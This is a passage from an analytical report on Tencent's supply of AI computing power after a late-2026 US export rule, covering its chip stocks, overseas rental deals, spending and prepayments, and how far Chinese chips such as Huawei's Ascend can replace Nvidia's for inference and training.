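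Lau's claim is therefore believable, although no independent measurement exists for Hunyuan. At these rates of progress, 2.5 to 2.8 times a year, a laboratory that lost 30% of its computing power and waited for better methods to make up the difference would release its model roughly four to five months later.

This estimate may be too optimistic for a company with few chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the measured progress came from a few changes, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. These changes helped more as the amount of computation grew, and small models had improved much more slowly than the usual estimates suggest. A laboratory that has to train at a smaller scale may therefore gain less from the same advance. It may also make fewer advances of its own, because it needs chips to test new methods.

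Rapid progress does not remove Tencent's disadvantage if its rivals make the same progress. If a competitor has five times as much computing power and both companies become 2.8 times as efficient over a year, Tencent's next model will be much better than Hy4, but the competitor can still put five times as much effective computation into its own. Customers choose between the models available at the time, so being better than last year's Hunyuan may not be enough to win them.

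Tencent can narrow the gap only if it improves faster than its rivals. It can do this to some extent, because a company that is behind can copy methods that others have already tested. In the model card for the Hy4 preview, Tencent credits DeepSeek and GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Zhipu, as inspiration for part of the design. A shortage also gives engineers a stronger reason to find ways to use less computing power. But American laboratories can read the same Chinese papers, and they keep many of their own methods private.

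In practice, laboratories use better methods to train more ambitious models, and still buy more chips. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, wanted K3 to have at least ten times the "equivalent" computation of earlier work, according to 吕. "Equivalent" probably includes gains in efficiency. If so, even with the 2.5-fold improvement, Moonshot still needed at least four times as much computing power. Yang expected the training to need tens of thousands of high-end chips, and Moonshot planned to spend more than half of the money it had raised on expanding its supply.

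## The computing power Tencent still has

Tencent does not publish a count of its AI chips. Its executives describe supply in general terms, and its accounts show how much it spends but not what it gets. Newspapers have reported some of its rental deals, citing unnamed sources. Tencent's computing power comes from Nvidia chips it owns in China, chips it rents there, chips it rents abroad, and Chinese chips. The November rule mainly affects the chips it rents abroad, and Tencent had reportedly just signed its largest deal for those.

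### From enough chips to too few

In November 2023, a month after BIS tightened its limits, Lau told analysts that Tencent had one of the largest stocks of AI chips in China. He said it had enough H800s to develop Hunyuan for at least a couple more generations. In May 2025, soon after the US blocked the H20, he said Tencent had enough high-end chips in stock to train a few more generations of models. In August 2025, he repeated that Tencent had enough chips for training.

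By November 2025 the assurance was more qualified. Sun reports in *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model Despite Chip Shortage* that Lau still considered the supply of GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes, sufficient for internal use. But he said that Tencent was using scarce chips itself before renting any out, and that its cloud revenue would otherwise be growing faster. In its presentation on the same call, Tencent (2025) said its business services had grown "despite supply chain constraints on sourcing GPUs".

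Capital expenditure in that quarter had fallen 24% from a year earlier, to 13 billion yuan. Managers blamed a change in the supply of AI chips and denied any change of strategy, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains*. They also said Tencent had "a sizable reserve" of top chips. Tencent also lowered its full-year spending forecast, as Dolphin Research's *Tencent (Minutes)* (2025) notes.

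Nine months later, Tang wrote about a severe shortage across the company. The earlier assurances may still have been true, since "enough" meant enough for Tencent's plans at the time. During 2026, Hunyuan's active parameters more than doubled, and WorkBuddy, which Tencent launched in March, became a heavy user of computing power. Computing power that was adequate for the 2025 plans could easily be too little for both.

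Some of the shortage Lau described in November 2026 probably results from decisions Tencent made well before the rule. 中国企业家杂志 reports that Tencent had bought computing power more conservatively than ByteDance and Alibaba. It is hard to say how many more chips Tencent could have bought, because supply was already limited.

### Chips in China

The most useful public estimate of Tencent's Nvidia chips is two years old. The market research firm Omdia estimated that Tencent ordered about 230,000 of them in 2024, based on companies' reported spending, server shipments and information from suppliers. Most were probably H20s, the main AI chip Nvidia could sell in China that year. An H20 has a TPP of about 2,370, or 15% of an H100's. If all the chips were H20s, the order would be worth:

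230,000 × 2,370 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 34,500 H100 equivalents

This understates their value for inference, because the H20 can move data in and out of memory faster than the H100, and memory speed often limits how fast a finished model runs. For training, however, Tencent's best chips in China may still be the H800s it bought in 2023, which are now two generations old. There is no reliable public figure for how many it has.

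The H200 would be an obvious addition, since it performs as many operations per second as the H100 and has more memory, but both governments have held it up. According to Kok and colleagues, Nvidia has confirmed that it stopped shipping H200s to China even though it had some US licences. They also cite a Reuters report of 5 November that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. It is unknown how many of these would have gone to Tencent, but 600,000 is far more than any estimate of its present stock. Tencent's shortage is therefore not entirely the result of US policy.

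Tencent also rents computing power, but doesn't say how much of it is in China. Rental costs usually appear under research and development, according to Dolphin Research. Excluding pay, Tencent spent 15.4 billion yuan on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 5 billion more than in the second. Dolphin Research attributes almost all of the increase to rentals and to depreciation, the gradual writing-off of equipment. Rentals in this category therefore cost at most 15.4 billion yuan, and probably much less.

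The November rule changes little for rentals inside China, because chips going there already needed a licence. But more companies will now look for chips in China. An analyst at Maybank told Kok and colleagues that he expected a fierce fight over domestic computing power. He thought Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu were best placed because they had invested early in their own data centres, while start-ups would have to rent from their rivals. This is a little at odds with the report that Tencent bought cautiously, though Tencent could be behind ByteDance and still far ahead of start-ups.

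The number of Chinese chips is just as uncertain. In June, DIGITIMES's *Tencent takes dual-track AI chip route with Canghai V2 and domestic partnerships* (2026) described a strategy of combining chips Tencent designs for its own products with chips from Chinese suppliers. Tencent's own designs may contribute little to Hunyuan's training, since the original Canghai was a video-processing chip. In November, Mitchell said the company was still adding capacity from Chinese suppliers, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). He discussed these chips in connection with inference, where they produce far more tokens than he had expected a year earlier.

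### Chips rented abroad

Tencent's largest reported rental is from the American company Oracle. The Financial Times reported in early October 2026, citing people familiar with the deal, that Tencent had leased more than 100,000 advanced AI chips in Oracle's data centres in South-East Asia for five years. ServerNews' *Tencent арендовала 100 тыс. чипов у Oracle чтобы ускорить развитие своих ИИ-систем* (2026) describes it as Tencent's largest such deal outside China. Patrizio's *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent* (2026) gives the price as $7 billion. Tencent intended to use the chips for training its next generation of models and for agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (2026).

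Neither company has said which chips these are. The price gives a hint, if all 100,000 chips were available for the full five years, or 43,800 hours:

$7 billion ÷ (100,000 × 43,800 hours) ≈ $1.60 per chip per hour

In *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, Downing (2026) puts the hourly cost at 43% below the standard rate for an H100. Oracle may have given a discount because the order was very large and Tencent paid for part of it in advance. The low price could also mean that many of the chips are older or weaker than the word "advanced" suggests.

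If the chips in the Oracle lease were all H100s, the lease would be about 130 times the threshold in the November rule. To stay below it, Oracle would have to spread the chips over more than 130 unconnected data centres. Nearly all of the lease therefore now needs a licence, though any service already running has until February. It is unclear how many of the chips were running when the rule took effect, or whether Oracle has applied for a licence.

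A smaller deal was reported after the rule took effect. Tencent is to use 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia through the British company Nscale, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report of about 1 December. Even if each GB300 counted only as much as the weaker B200, the 6,000 chips would equal almost 14,000 H100 equivalents, or 18 times the threshold. Indonesia is one of the five countries to which any shipment needs a licence, and Nscale cannot use the exemption for American companies. If the chips had not arrived by 19 November, Nscale probably needs a licence both to import them and to rent them to Tencent.

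Tencent's arrangement in Japan is older. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent was using Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, at the Japanese company Datasection through an intermediary. Datasection had about 15,000 of these chips under contract, mostly for Tencent, which would be equivalent to up to 34,000 H100s. In July 2026 Datasection began receiving servers with the newer B300 at a data centre in Japan, according to Telecompaper's *DataSection deploys Nvidia B300 GPU servers to Japan's first AI data centre*, but the report does not link the new servers to Tencent.

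Datasection will need a licence to keep providing Tencent with this much computing power after the February deadline. It could instead keep the chips and look for Japanese customers. Datasection could manage that change, but Tencent would lose all the computing power Datasection provides.

Tencent also runs some of its own Nvidia chips abroad. Yicai Global reported in November 2025 that the company was using A100s and H100s overseas for its cloud and games businesses. Yicai also reported that Lau said on the November 2026 call that less advanced computing power was available whether Chinese companies rented or built it overseas. His remark about companies' own data centres therefore seems to refer to those they build abroad.

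These reports suggest that Tencent was relying on chips in other countries for much of its new training capacity. If the Oracle chips are comparable to H100s, the three deals come to nearly 150,000 H100 equivalents, over four times the estimate for its 2024 order. The chips would have been spread over several sites and partly used for inference, and Tencent may never have received many of them. But the illustrative run for a model like Hy4 needed only 10,000 H100s for a month, and Tencent can probably still manage a run of that size with the chips it has in China. Losing the rentals would matter more for a much larger model and the experiments that come before it.

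### What the accounts show

In August 2026, Tencent's managers put training larger Hunyuan models first among the uses of its capital expenditure, according to *WorkBuddy存在感极强* (卫夕指北, 2026). Spending rose to 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, up 527% from the same quarter of 2025. That percentage exaggerates the change because shortages had held spending down to 13 billion yuan a year earlier. Spending rose 54% from the second quarter of 2026.

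Tencent's cash position shows the scale of its commitments more clearly. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus what it pays for equipment and certain other items. 韦 (2026), in *腾讯三季度资本开支升至814亿元*, gives the breakdown for the third quarter. Operations brought in only 2.6 billion yuan, and Tencent paid 65.1 billion for capital expenditure, 4.6 billion for media content and 2 billion for leases. That leaves minus 69.1 billion. Without prepayments for computing power, the figure would have been plus 16.9 billion, and from the difference 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI* (2026) works out prepayments of 86 billion. The figures for the second quarter, which 万 (2026), in *腾讯Q2营收同比增长11%超预期*, reports, allow the same calculation:

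| Billion yuan | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | 52.8 | 81.4 |
| Free cash flow | −13.8 | −69.1 |
| Free cash flow without prepayments | 37.6 | 16.9 |
| Implied prepayments | 51.4 | 86.0 |
| Cash minus debt at the end of the quarter | 58.2 | −13.7 |

Over the six months Tencent paid more than 137 billion yuan in advance. At the end of March it held 146.9 billion yuan more in cash than it owed, according to 卫夕指北, and by the end of September it owed 13.7 billion more than it held. It is in no financial danger, since its shares in other listed companies are worth over 500 billion yuan. But it has started to borrow for computing power, which suggests it no longer thinks its old stock is enough.

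None of these sums can be converted into a number of chips. Capital expenditure also covers data centres, land, offices and intellectual property, according to Tencent's results announcement. The price of equipment matters even more. If Tencent had spent all 81.4 billion on B300 servers, it would have received about 33,000 chips at the recent Chinese price of 20 million yuan per eight-chip server, or 163,000 at the price from the start of the year. Tencent presumably pays less than a buyer looking for a single server, but Lau said that equipment prices were high and would stay high in 2027.

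The timing of payments adds to the difficulty. The 81.4 billion of capital expenditure is 16.3 billion more than Tencent paid in cash for such items during the quarter, and Dolphin Research suggests that it had already paid for some of them in advance. The 86 billion of prepayments is money paid before the supplier provides any computing power. Tencent counts it in its operating cash flow, where companies normally record services rather than equipment purchases, so much of it may be for rented chips. Dolphin Research, however, treats most of Tencent's cash spending as hardware purchases.

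Depreciation gives a rough idea of how much equipment has gone into use, because a company starts depreciating a server only when it is ready to work. Tencent's depreciation of buildings and equipment rose from 9.6 billion yuan in the second quarter to 12 billion in the third. If a server lasts five years, or 20 quarters, the increase corresponds to about 49 billion yuan of new equipment. That is well below the 81.4 billion of capital expenditure, and about a third of the 151 billion that Tencent paid out in cash and prepayments. The estimate is probably somewhat low, because equipment installed late in the quarter adds little to that quarter's depreciation and old equipment drops out of the total. Even so, much of the computing power Tencent had paid for was probably not yet running at the end of September.

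### The contracts Tencent is leaving

Dolphin Research asked on the evening of the results how much of the prepayments was for restricted chips abroad. Mitchell's remark about leaving some prepaid contracts only partly answers this, since he gave no amount and named no suppliers. The $7 billion Oracle lease would fit his description, since ChinaTechNews estimates that Tencent pays 30% of it upfront. But that is only about 14 billion yuan, a tenth of Tencent's prepayments over the two quarters. Even if Tencent is giving up the whole lease, most of the money must have gone elsewhere, some of it probably to suppliers in China.

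Mitchell also called spending in the second and third quarters abnormally high. He said Tencent had now signed the long-term contracts it wanted and that he expected prepayments to fall. This is a little odd, because Tencent is also leaving some of those contracts. The most likely explanation is that the remaining contracts are mostly with suppliers the rule doesn't affect. Mitchell may instead have meant only that Tencent had finished signing contracts, regardless of how many will be fulfilled.

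Any refunds would do little to make up for the contracts Tencent is leaving, because prices have risen and many suppliers have nothing to sell. Dolphin Research wonders whether Tencent might use unspent money to buy back its own shares, which would please some investors but would not help it produce a model sooner.

Tencent expects its spending on equipment to stay near its peak through 2027, according to Yicai Global. Lau said the company could use the resulting infrastructure to train successive generations of models, and that he expected its finances to improve markedly in 2028. He seems to think Tencent can still build a great deal of capacity. But that is little reassurance about the next version of Hunyuan, which Tencent will have to train long before 2028.

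If Tencent continues to report free cash flow with and without prepayments, the difference in its next two sets of results should show whether refunds have begun to exceed new payments. It will not show which supplier is paying the refunds or how many chips Tencent has lost.

### Renting chips out during a shortage

In 2025 Lau's rule was that Tencent used scarce chips itself before offering them to customers. In November 2026 he said Tencent would offer part of its new computing power to paying customers, although it was running short of computing power for training. Rental revenue rose by more than 30%, but the sources disagree on the period. 卫夕指北 reports the rise as growth over the previous quarter, and 智东西 as growth over a year. The quarterly reading fits better with the recent change of policy, and 卫夕指北 lists the figure alongside other quarterly growth figures.

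The revenue from the chips Tencent moved to rentals is fairly small. Dolphin Research estimates that Tencent's cloud revenue grew by only a little over 1 billion yuan during the quarter. About 42,000 chips would earn that much in three months at $1.60 per chip per hour, the rate Tencent reportedly pays Oracle. Tencent probably moved far fewer chips than that, because WorkBuddy and the sale of access to models also contributed to the growth. The number could be higher if the chips are weak and rent for less. But even 10,000 chips would matter to the Hunyuan team if they were the right kind and in the right place.

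Tencent may well be short of chips for training even as it rents out others. Recent gains in efficiency have freed chips that it had been using for inference. Many of these are likely to be H20s or Chinese chips, which are much less useful for a large training run. Renting them out makes sense if they would otherwise sit idle. But if Tencent is also doing it to satisfy investors, it may be renting out some computing power that its own engineers could have used.

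The decision is weak evidence against Lau's warning, because a company can have spare chips for inference and still lack a large, well-connected cluster for training. A serious shortage would be less plausible if Tencent were renting out such clusters, but it has not said which chips its customers get.

### Chinese companies' computing power abroad

Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that roughly 30% of Chinese companies' AI computing power is overseas, Kok and colleagues report. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, projected that this overseas capacity would grow from about one million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If both figures are right, Chinese companies have access to about 3.3 million H100 equivalents, 2.3 million of them in China. The two organisations may define computing power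 differently, so this total is only approximate.

Losing all of their overseas capacity would cut Chinese companies' computing power by 30%, which made a training run 43% longer in the earlier example. In practice, they could keep rentals below the threshold and any that receive a licence. But they would also lose the expected growth of 1.8 million H100 equivalents in 2027, which is nearly twice what they have abroad now. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would replace a third of that growth if Beijing let them in.

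Tencent may depend on overseas chips more or less than the average. The Oracle lease alone would be about a tenth of all Chinese companies' overseas capacity if its chips are comparable to H100s and are all running by the end of 2026. That is a large share for one contract, but calculating what percentage of Tencent's computing power is at risk requires knowing how much it has in China.

### What Tencent has disclosed and what remains unknown

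| | Disclosed by Tencent | Reported or estimated by others | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips owned in China | "A sizable reserve" of top chips in November 2025, location not given | Omdia: about 230,000 Nvidia chips ordered in 2024 | How many it has now, and how many suit training |
| Chips rented in China | No separate figure | Dolphin Research: rentals are part of 15.4 billion yuan of research costs in the third quarter | Number, type and share of the rental costs |
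| Chips rented abroad | Less advanced computing power available | Financial Times: over 100,000 from Oracle, 6,000 through Nscale, most of 15,000 at Datasection | How many were running, and which rentals will get licences |
| Chinese chips | Capacity still growing, inference possible on a "surprisingly limited number" | DIGITIMES: a mix of Tencent's own designs and outside suppliers | Number, and how many it uses for training |
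| Spending in the third quarter | Capital expenditure of 81.4 billion yuan, of which it treats prepayments separately | 智东西: prepayments of 86 billion yuan | How many chips the money will buy, and when they will arrive |
| Prepaid contracts | Leaving some, refunds possible | No estimate | Suppliers, amounts and lost chips |
| All Chinese companies' capacity abroad | No figure | Hutong Research: about 30% of their total; Institute for Progress: one million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 | Tencent's share |

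## How far Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's

Chinese chips can already run Tencent's trained models, and Tencent could probably move most of its inference to them if it could buy enough. Training its next large Hunyuan model on them would be much harder. Other Chinese companies have trained models of comparable size on Huawei's chips, but Tencent has not reported doing so, and the factories that make these chips cannot meet current demand.

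### Why inference moves more easily

To run a finished model, a company needs only enough chips to hold one copy of it. Each such group of chips handles its requests from start to finish without the others, so the company can serve twice as many users by setting up twice as many groups. It can therefore largely make up for slow chips by using more of them.

These groups can be small. vLLM is an open-source program for running large models, and its guide for Huawei's Ascend chips uses a compressed version of Hy4 preview that takes up about 762 GB. A Huawei Atlas 800 A3 server has eight chips with 128 GB of memory each, or 1,024 GB in total, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*. A copy of Hy4 should fit in one server, leaving about 260 GB for users' text. The equivalent instructions for Nvidia chips also split one copy across eight. Tencent's previous model, which has 295 billion parameters,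 runs on one of the newer Ascend servers or several older ones, according to *Hy3*, from the documentation for SGLang, a program similar to vLLM. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W4A8)*, from the Chinese software company Alauda, describes running a smaller DeepSeek model on eight older Ascend chips with only 32 GB each.

The basic software for running Hunyuan on Huawei's chips exists, though some of it is unfinished. The vLLM guide for Hy4 preview lists several features as unverified. One of them assigns reading prompts and writing responses to separate chips, which large services do to handle more requests. Tencent may well have its own software for this.

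Other Chinese chip designers also support Hy4. MetaX announced that the model ran on its chips the day Tencent published the parameters, according to 每日经济新闻's *沐曦股份曦云C系列GPU率先完成腾讯混元Hy4 Day 0适配* (2026). Such announcements are good advertising for a chip designer, and this one is not evidence that Tencent buys from MetaX.

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. Besides the parameters, the chips have to store the planned adjustment to each parameter and a record of past adjustments. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 12.3 TB for a model the size of Hy4. That would fill the memory of 96 chips with 128 GB each before they process any text. Companies use thousands of chips to finish training in a reasonable time.

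The chips also have to work in sync. Each processes its share of the training text and calculates how the parameters should change. The chips then combine their results, update the model and start the next step, and they repeat this many thousands of times. For a model like Hy4, one full set of adjustments takes up about 1.5 TB even at two bytes each. A mixture-of-experts model adds to the traffic, because the experts sit on different chips and every layer has to send tokens to the right ones and collect the results. If the links between chips are slow, the processors sit idle, and one slow chip can hold up all the others.

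Chip failures also disrupt training more than they disrupt running a finished model. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s. That is one for every 51,000 hours, or nearly six years, of work by a single chip. At the same rate, a group of eight chips running a finished model would fail about once every nine months, and other groups could take over its requests. A training run on 10,000 chips would stop about every five hours. If a Chinese chip failed three times as often, the group of eight would still run for about three months between failures, but the training run would stop about every 100 minutes.

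Training is also more sensitive than inference to arithmetic errors. A chip that rounds a number slightly differently during inference may change a word in one answer. In training, the error enters the model's parameters and affects every later step, and enough such errors can make the model suddenly worse. Engineers then have to find out whether the cause is the data, the design of the model or the chip.

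Training also requires more of the software than inference does. Inference only runs the model forwards, while training also traces each error back through every layer to work out the adjustments. Nvidia's engineers and outside developers have worked on its software, CUDA, for nearly two decades. Tencent would have to rewrite and test some of Hunyuan's operations for a different chip, and do so again whenever its researchers tried a new model design.

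### How many chips a "surprisingly limited number" might be

Mitchell did not say how many Chinese chips Tencent needs for inference. A rough estimate can start from WorkBuddy, whose users go through more than 100 trillion tokens a day:

100 trillion ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.16 billion tokens per second

The number of chips then depends on how many tokens each can process:

1.16 billion ÷ 5,000 tokens per second ≈ 231,000 chips

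1.16 billion ÷ 50,000 tokens per second ≈ 23,000 chips

The lower speed is roughly what DeepSeek has achieved in practice. In early 2025 it published figures for one day of its service, in which an average of about 1,800 H800s handled 776 billion tokens, or roughly 5,000 tokens per chip per second. At this speed, WorkBuddy would need about as many chips as Omdia estimates Tencent ordered from Nvidia in 2024, which is not a limited number. The higher speed is ten times what DeepSeek achieved, but it is plausible for an office agent.

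The main reason is cached input. When an agent rereads the same text, the service can load the intermediate results it saved from the first reading, which takes much less work than recalculating them. Tencent prices Hy4 Flash accordingly, at 0.5 yuan per million tokens of new input and 0.02 yuan for cached input, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯发布Hy4 flash* (2026). Output costs 2 yuan because the model has to write its tokens one after another.

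The size of the model matters too. Hy4 Flash has 224 billion parameters and uses 12 billion for each token, about a quarter of the 49 billion that Hy4 uses. Tencent also trained it to finish tasks with about half as much output. In Tencent's own tests, the average office task costs a twentieth as much as it does with Hy4. Part of that saving comes from using fewer tokens, so it doesn't mean that a chip can process 20 times as many tokens.

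Chips also work more efficiently when they serve many users at once, which is called batching. To generate a token, a chip has to fetch the model's active parameters from memory, and this often takes longer than the calculation. If it generates the next token for 50 users at the same time, it can reuse much of what it fetches. The memory taken up by each user's stored text often limits how many users can be served at once. Hy4 Flash needs only a sixth as much of this memory as Hy4, so a server can handle many more users together.

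Speeds reported by Huawei's engineers in 2025 allow a better estimate. They reported that one Ascend 910C running DeepSeek-R1, a model with 37 billion active parameters, could read about 6,700 tokens of new input per second or write about 1,900 tokens of output. The table below applies these speeds to 1.16 billion tokens per second and adjusts them in proportion to each model's active parameters. It assumes that cached input takes no computing time. The first mix of cached input, new input and output is close to what DeepSeek reported for its service, and the other two are assumptions about an agent that rereads a lot.

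| Cached input / new input / output | Ascend 910Cs if all tokens came from Hy4 | Ascend 910Cs if all came from Hy4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 44% / 34% / 22% | 249,000 | 61,000 |
| 80% / 17% / 3% | 63,000 | 15,000 |
| 90% / 9% / 1% | 29,000 | 7,000 |

The real numbers would be higher because Huawei measured its speeds under favourable conditions, loading cached text takes some time, and people use an office agent mostly during working hours. If peak demand is two and a half times the average, Tencent needs two and a half times as many chips or has to make users wait. Even so, a few tens of thousands of Ascend 910Cs could plausibly serve 100 trillion tokens a day if most of those tokens were cached and came from Hy4 Flash. That many chips probably would not be enough if users chose Hy4 for most of their work.

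Mitchell's remark fits this fairly well. In 第一财经's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026), he ties it to efficient models like Hy4 Flash, as Lau did when he said domestic supply should cover inference. That forecast is reasonable if Tencent's customers keep choosing small models, but Tencent also wants to sell them its best model. According to 卫夕指北, Lau told analysts that Flash was for winning customers and the stronger models were for making money from them.

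Tencent may not process all of WorkBuddy's tokens itself. Many users choose other companies' models, and Lau said that WorkBuddy had become the largest customer of nearly all of China's open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Tencent can run such a model on its own chips or pay the developer for access, in which case the developer supplies the chips. As 卫夕指北 notes, Tencent has not said how much of WorkBuddy's use each method accounts for. Mitchell was also talking about the cloud business, so he may not have meant all of WorkBuddy's use.

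Use of Hunyuan models alone has since reached the same level. On 2 December Tencent announced that Hy4 and Hy4 Flash together had processed more than 100 trillion tokens in a day, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元：Hy4系列单日调用量破100万亿* (2026). This figure includes use outside WorkBuddy. OpenCode, a programming tool popular outside China, processed 125 trillion tokens with Hy4 Flash in the last two weeks of November, or about 9 trillion a day. The estimate above is therefore roughly right for Hunyuan as a whole, but Tencent would need more chips for any other companies' models it runs itself.

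### Chips Tencent buys and designs

Tencent's main Chinese suppliers appear to be Huawei and Enflame, a Shanghai designer of AI chips. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report based on four people familiar with the matter, links both to Tencent but mentions Cambricon, another Chinese designer, only as a supplier to ByteDance. A Tencent Cloud executive said in September 2025 that the company had adapted its systems to all mainstream Chinese chips, which would normally include Cambricon's and Hygon's. But a cloud company can support a chip without ordering many, and there is no good public evidence that Tencent has placed a large order with Cambricon or Hygon.

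Enflame's prospectus for a stock market listing in Shanghai showed that Tencent owned about 20% of the company and accounted for 72% of its sales in the first nine months of 2025. Those sales to Tencent came to only about 390 million yuan, less than 1% of the nearly 60 billion yuan in Tencent's capital expenditure over the same months. The orders may have grown a lot since then, but Enflame would have to expand enormously to replace a supplier like Nvidia.

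Tencent announced its own inference chip, Zixiao, in 2021. Zixiao and Canghai, another Tencent chip, can take work off other chips, but neither is an obvious replacement for the H100 in training a large language model.

Huawei's chips come closest to Nvidia's on paper:

| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed, trillion operations per second | Memory | Memory speed | Link speed to other chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
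| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 180 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,504 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 784 GB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2,000 GB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 2,000 GB/s |

The figures for the two Ascend 950 chips come from Huawei's September 2025 announcement. The 910C is about three quarters as fast as the H100 but has more memory, and it is five times as fast as the H20. Replacing H20s with 910Cs would be an improvement for many purposes. Replacing each B200 rented in Japan would take three 910Cs and more electricity.

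Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for processing input and for recommendation systems, which explains its slow memory. The 950DT is for generating output and for training. Huawei planned to release it only in the last quarter of 2026, so even if it is on time, few buyers will have a large cluster ready by the time Tencent trains the next Hunyuan model.

Enflame presented its L600 in 2025 as a chip for both training and inference. It has 144 GB of memory, the same as the 950DT, but memory capacity is a poor indicator of how well thousands of these chips would work together. Specifications in general are a better guide to inference performance than to training performance, which depends heavily on software and reliability.

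### Models trained on Chinese chips

Huawei has given the most detailed evidence that very large models can be trained on Chinese chips. In April 2025 its researchers described Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, all active for every token. They trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips and reported using more than half of the chips' peak speed. A month later they described Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model close to Hy4 in size, with 718 billion parameters, of which 39 billion are active. They trained it with about 6,000 Ascend chips and achieved 30% of peak speed.

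A share of 30% is not far below the 35% that DeepSeek achieved with Nvidia's chips. The Hy4-sized run in the earlier example, which took 29 days on 10,000 H100s, would take about 45 days on 10,000 Ascend 910Cs at 30% of peak speed, if nothing went wrong. But Huawei's researchers could get help from the people who designed the chips and wrote their software. They also wanted to show customers that the chips worked, so they had good reason to persist through problems that might have led another company to give up.

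Outside companies have had mixed results. China Telecom, a state-owned telephone company, trained a 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend chips, according to a December 2026 headline on the technology site ITBear. That is a large training run by a customer, though the model has just over a third as many parameters as Hy4. A state-owned company is also under more pressure than Tencent to use domestic equipment, even if foreign chips would produce a better model sooner.

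iFlytek, a Chinese company known for speech recognition, reported in 2025 that when it began training a reasoning model on Huawei's chips, it got only about 20% of the efficiency it would have expected from Nvidia's. Months of work with Huawei raised this to nearly 80%. So the gap can close a good deal, but a company has to spend time on closing it before it gets any benefit.

The best-known failure to train a model on Chinese chips is DeepSeek's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, encouraged by the authorities, had tried to train its next reasoning model on Huawei's Ascend chips but did not manage a single successful run, even with a team of Huawei engineers in its offices. The newspaper's sources blamed unstable chips, slow links and weaker software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Huawei chips for inference. Its engineers are among the best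 in China at getting the most out of limited hardware, so Tencent is unlikely to find the switch easy. But the attempt is more than a year old, and both the chips and the software have improved since.

In March 2025, Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, described training a model with 290 billion parameters on several kinds of chips, reportedly including Chinese ones. Small changes in the hardware or the model's structure could make the error rate jump. Ant finished the model and estimated that using cheaper chips cut the cost of training by about a fifth.

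Moore Threads, a Chinese designer of graphics and AI chips, announced on 30 November 2026 that it had adapted its MTT S5000 chip to train Hy4 itself. DoNews's *摩尔线程完成腾讯混元 Hy4 模型训练适配* (2026) reports that the company cut the model from 78 layers with up to 257 experts each to six layers and 64 experts, then trained it on 16 chips for 400 steps. At the end, the average prediction error on text held back for testing was 4.4, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 81 equally likely tokens. The test showed that the software could carry out each part of the training correctly enough for the model to improve. It could not show much about slow links or frequent failures, which become serious problems only with far more chips.

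Tencent may be able to use Chinese chips for parts of the training other than the main run. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which is a form of inference. Small groups of Ascend chips could run these attempts while a smaller Nvidia cluster updates the model. The Ascend chips could also generate practice problems for later models. But two kinds of chip can give slightly different probabilities for the same token, which can make reinforcement learning unstable, so engineers would have to correct for the difference.

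In the near term, this could help Tencent more than a full switch, because Tencent reported a large increase in later training for Hy4 preview. Moving everyday inference to Chinese chips also frees Nvidia chips. But many of the freed chips are probably H20s, and Tencent would need about 67,000 H20s to match the peak speed of 10,000 H100s. Linking that many chips would add delays.

### Limits on manufacturing

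Huawei designs its own AI chips, but SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, now makes most of them. Export controls prevent SMIC from buying the most advanced manufacturing machines, so it uses older ones and repeats some steps several times, which takes longer and tends to spoil more chips. AI chips also need stacks of fast memory, and the US restricted exports of these to China in December 2024.

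SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek have to wait more than a year for the latest chips, a Maybank analyst told Kok and colleagues. The 98% figure is probably for the whole company, which also makes many simpler chips, so it may not show how busy the AI chip lines are. The waiting time is better evidence of that. If Tencent placed a new order in December 2026 and waited as long as DeepSeek, the chips would arrive in 2028.

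Tencent may get better treatment than DeepSeek. It is a much larger customer, pays in advance, and may have placed orders long before the November rule. Its Chinese capacity is still growing, so some chips are arriving. But Alibaba, ByteDance and the state-owned telecom companies want the same chips, and SMIC can't supply all of them at once.

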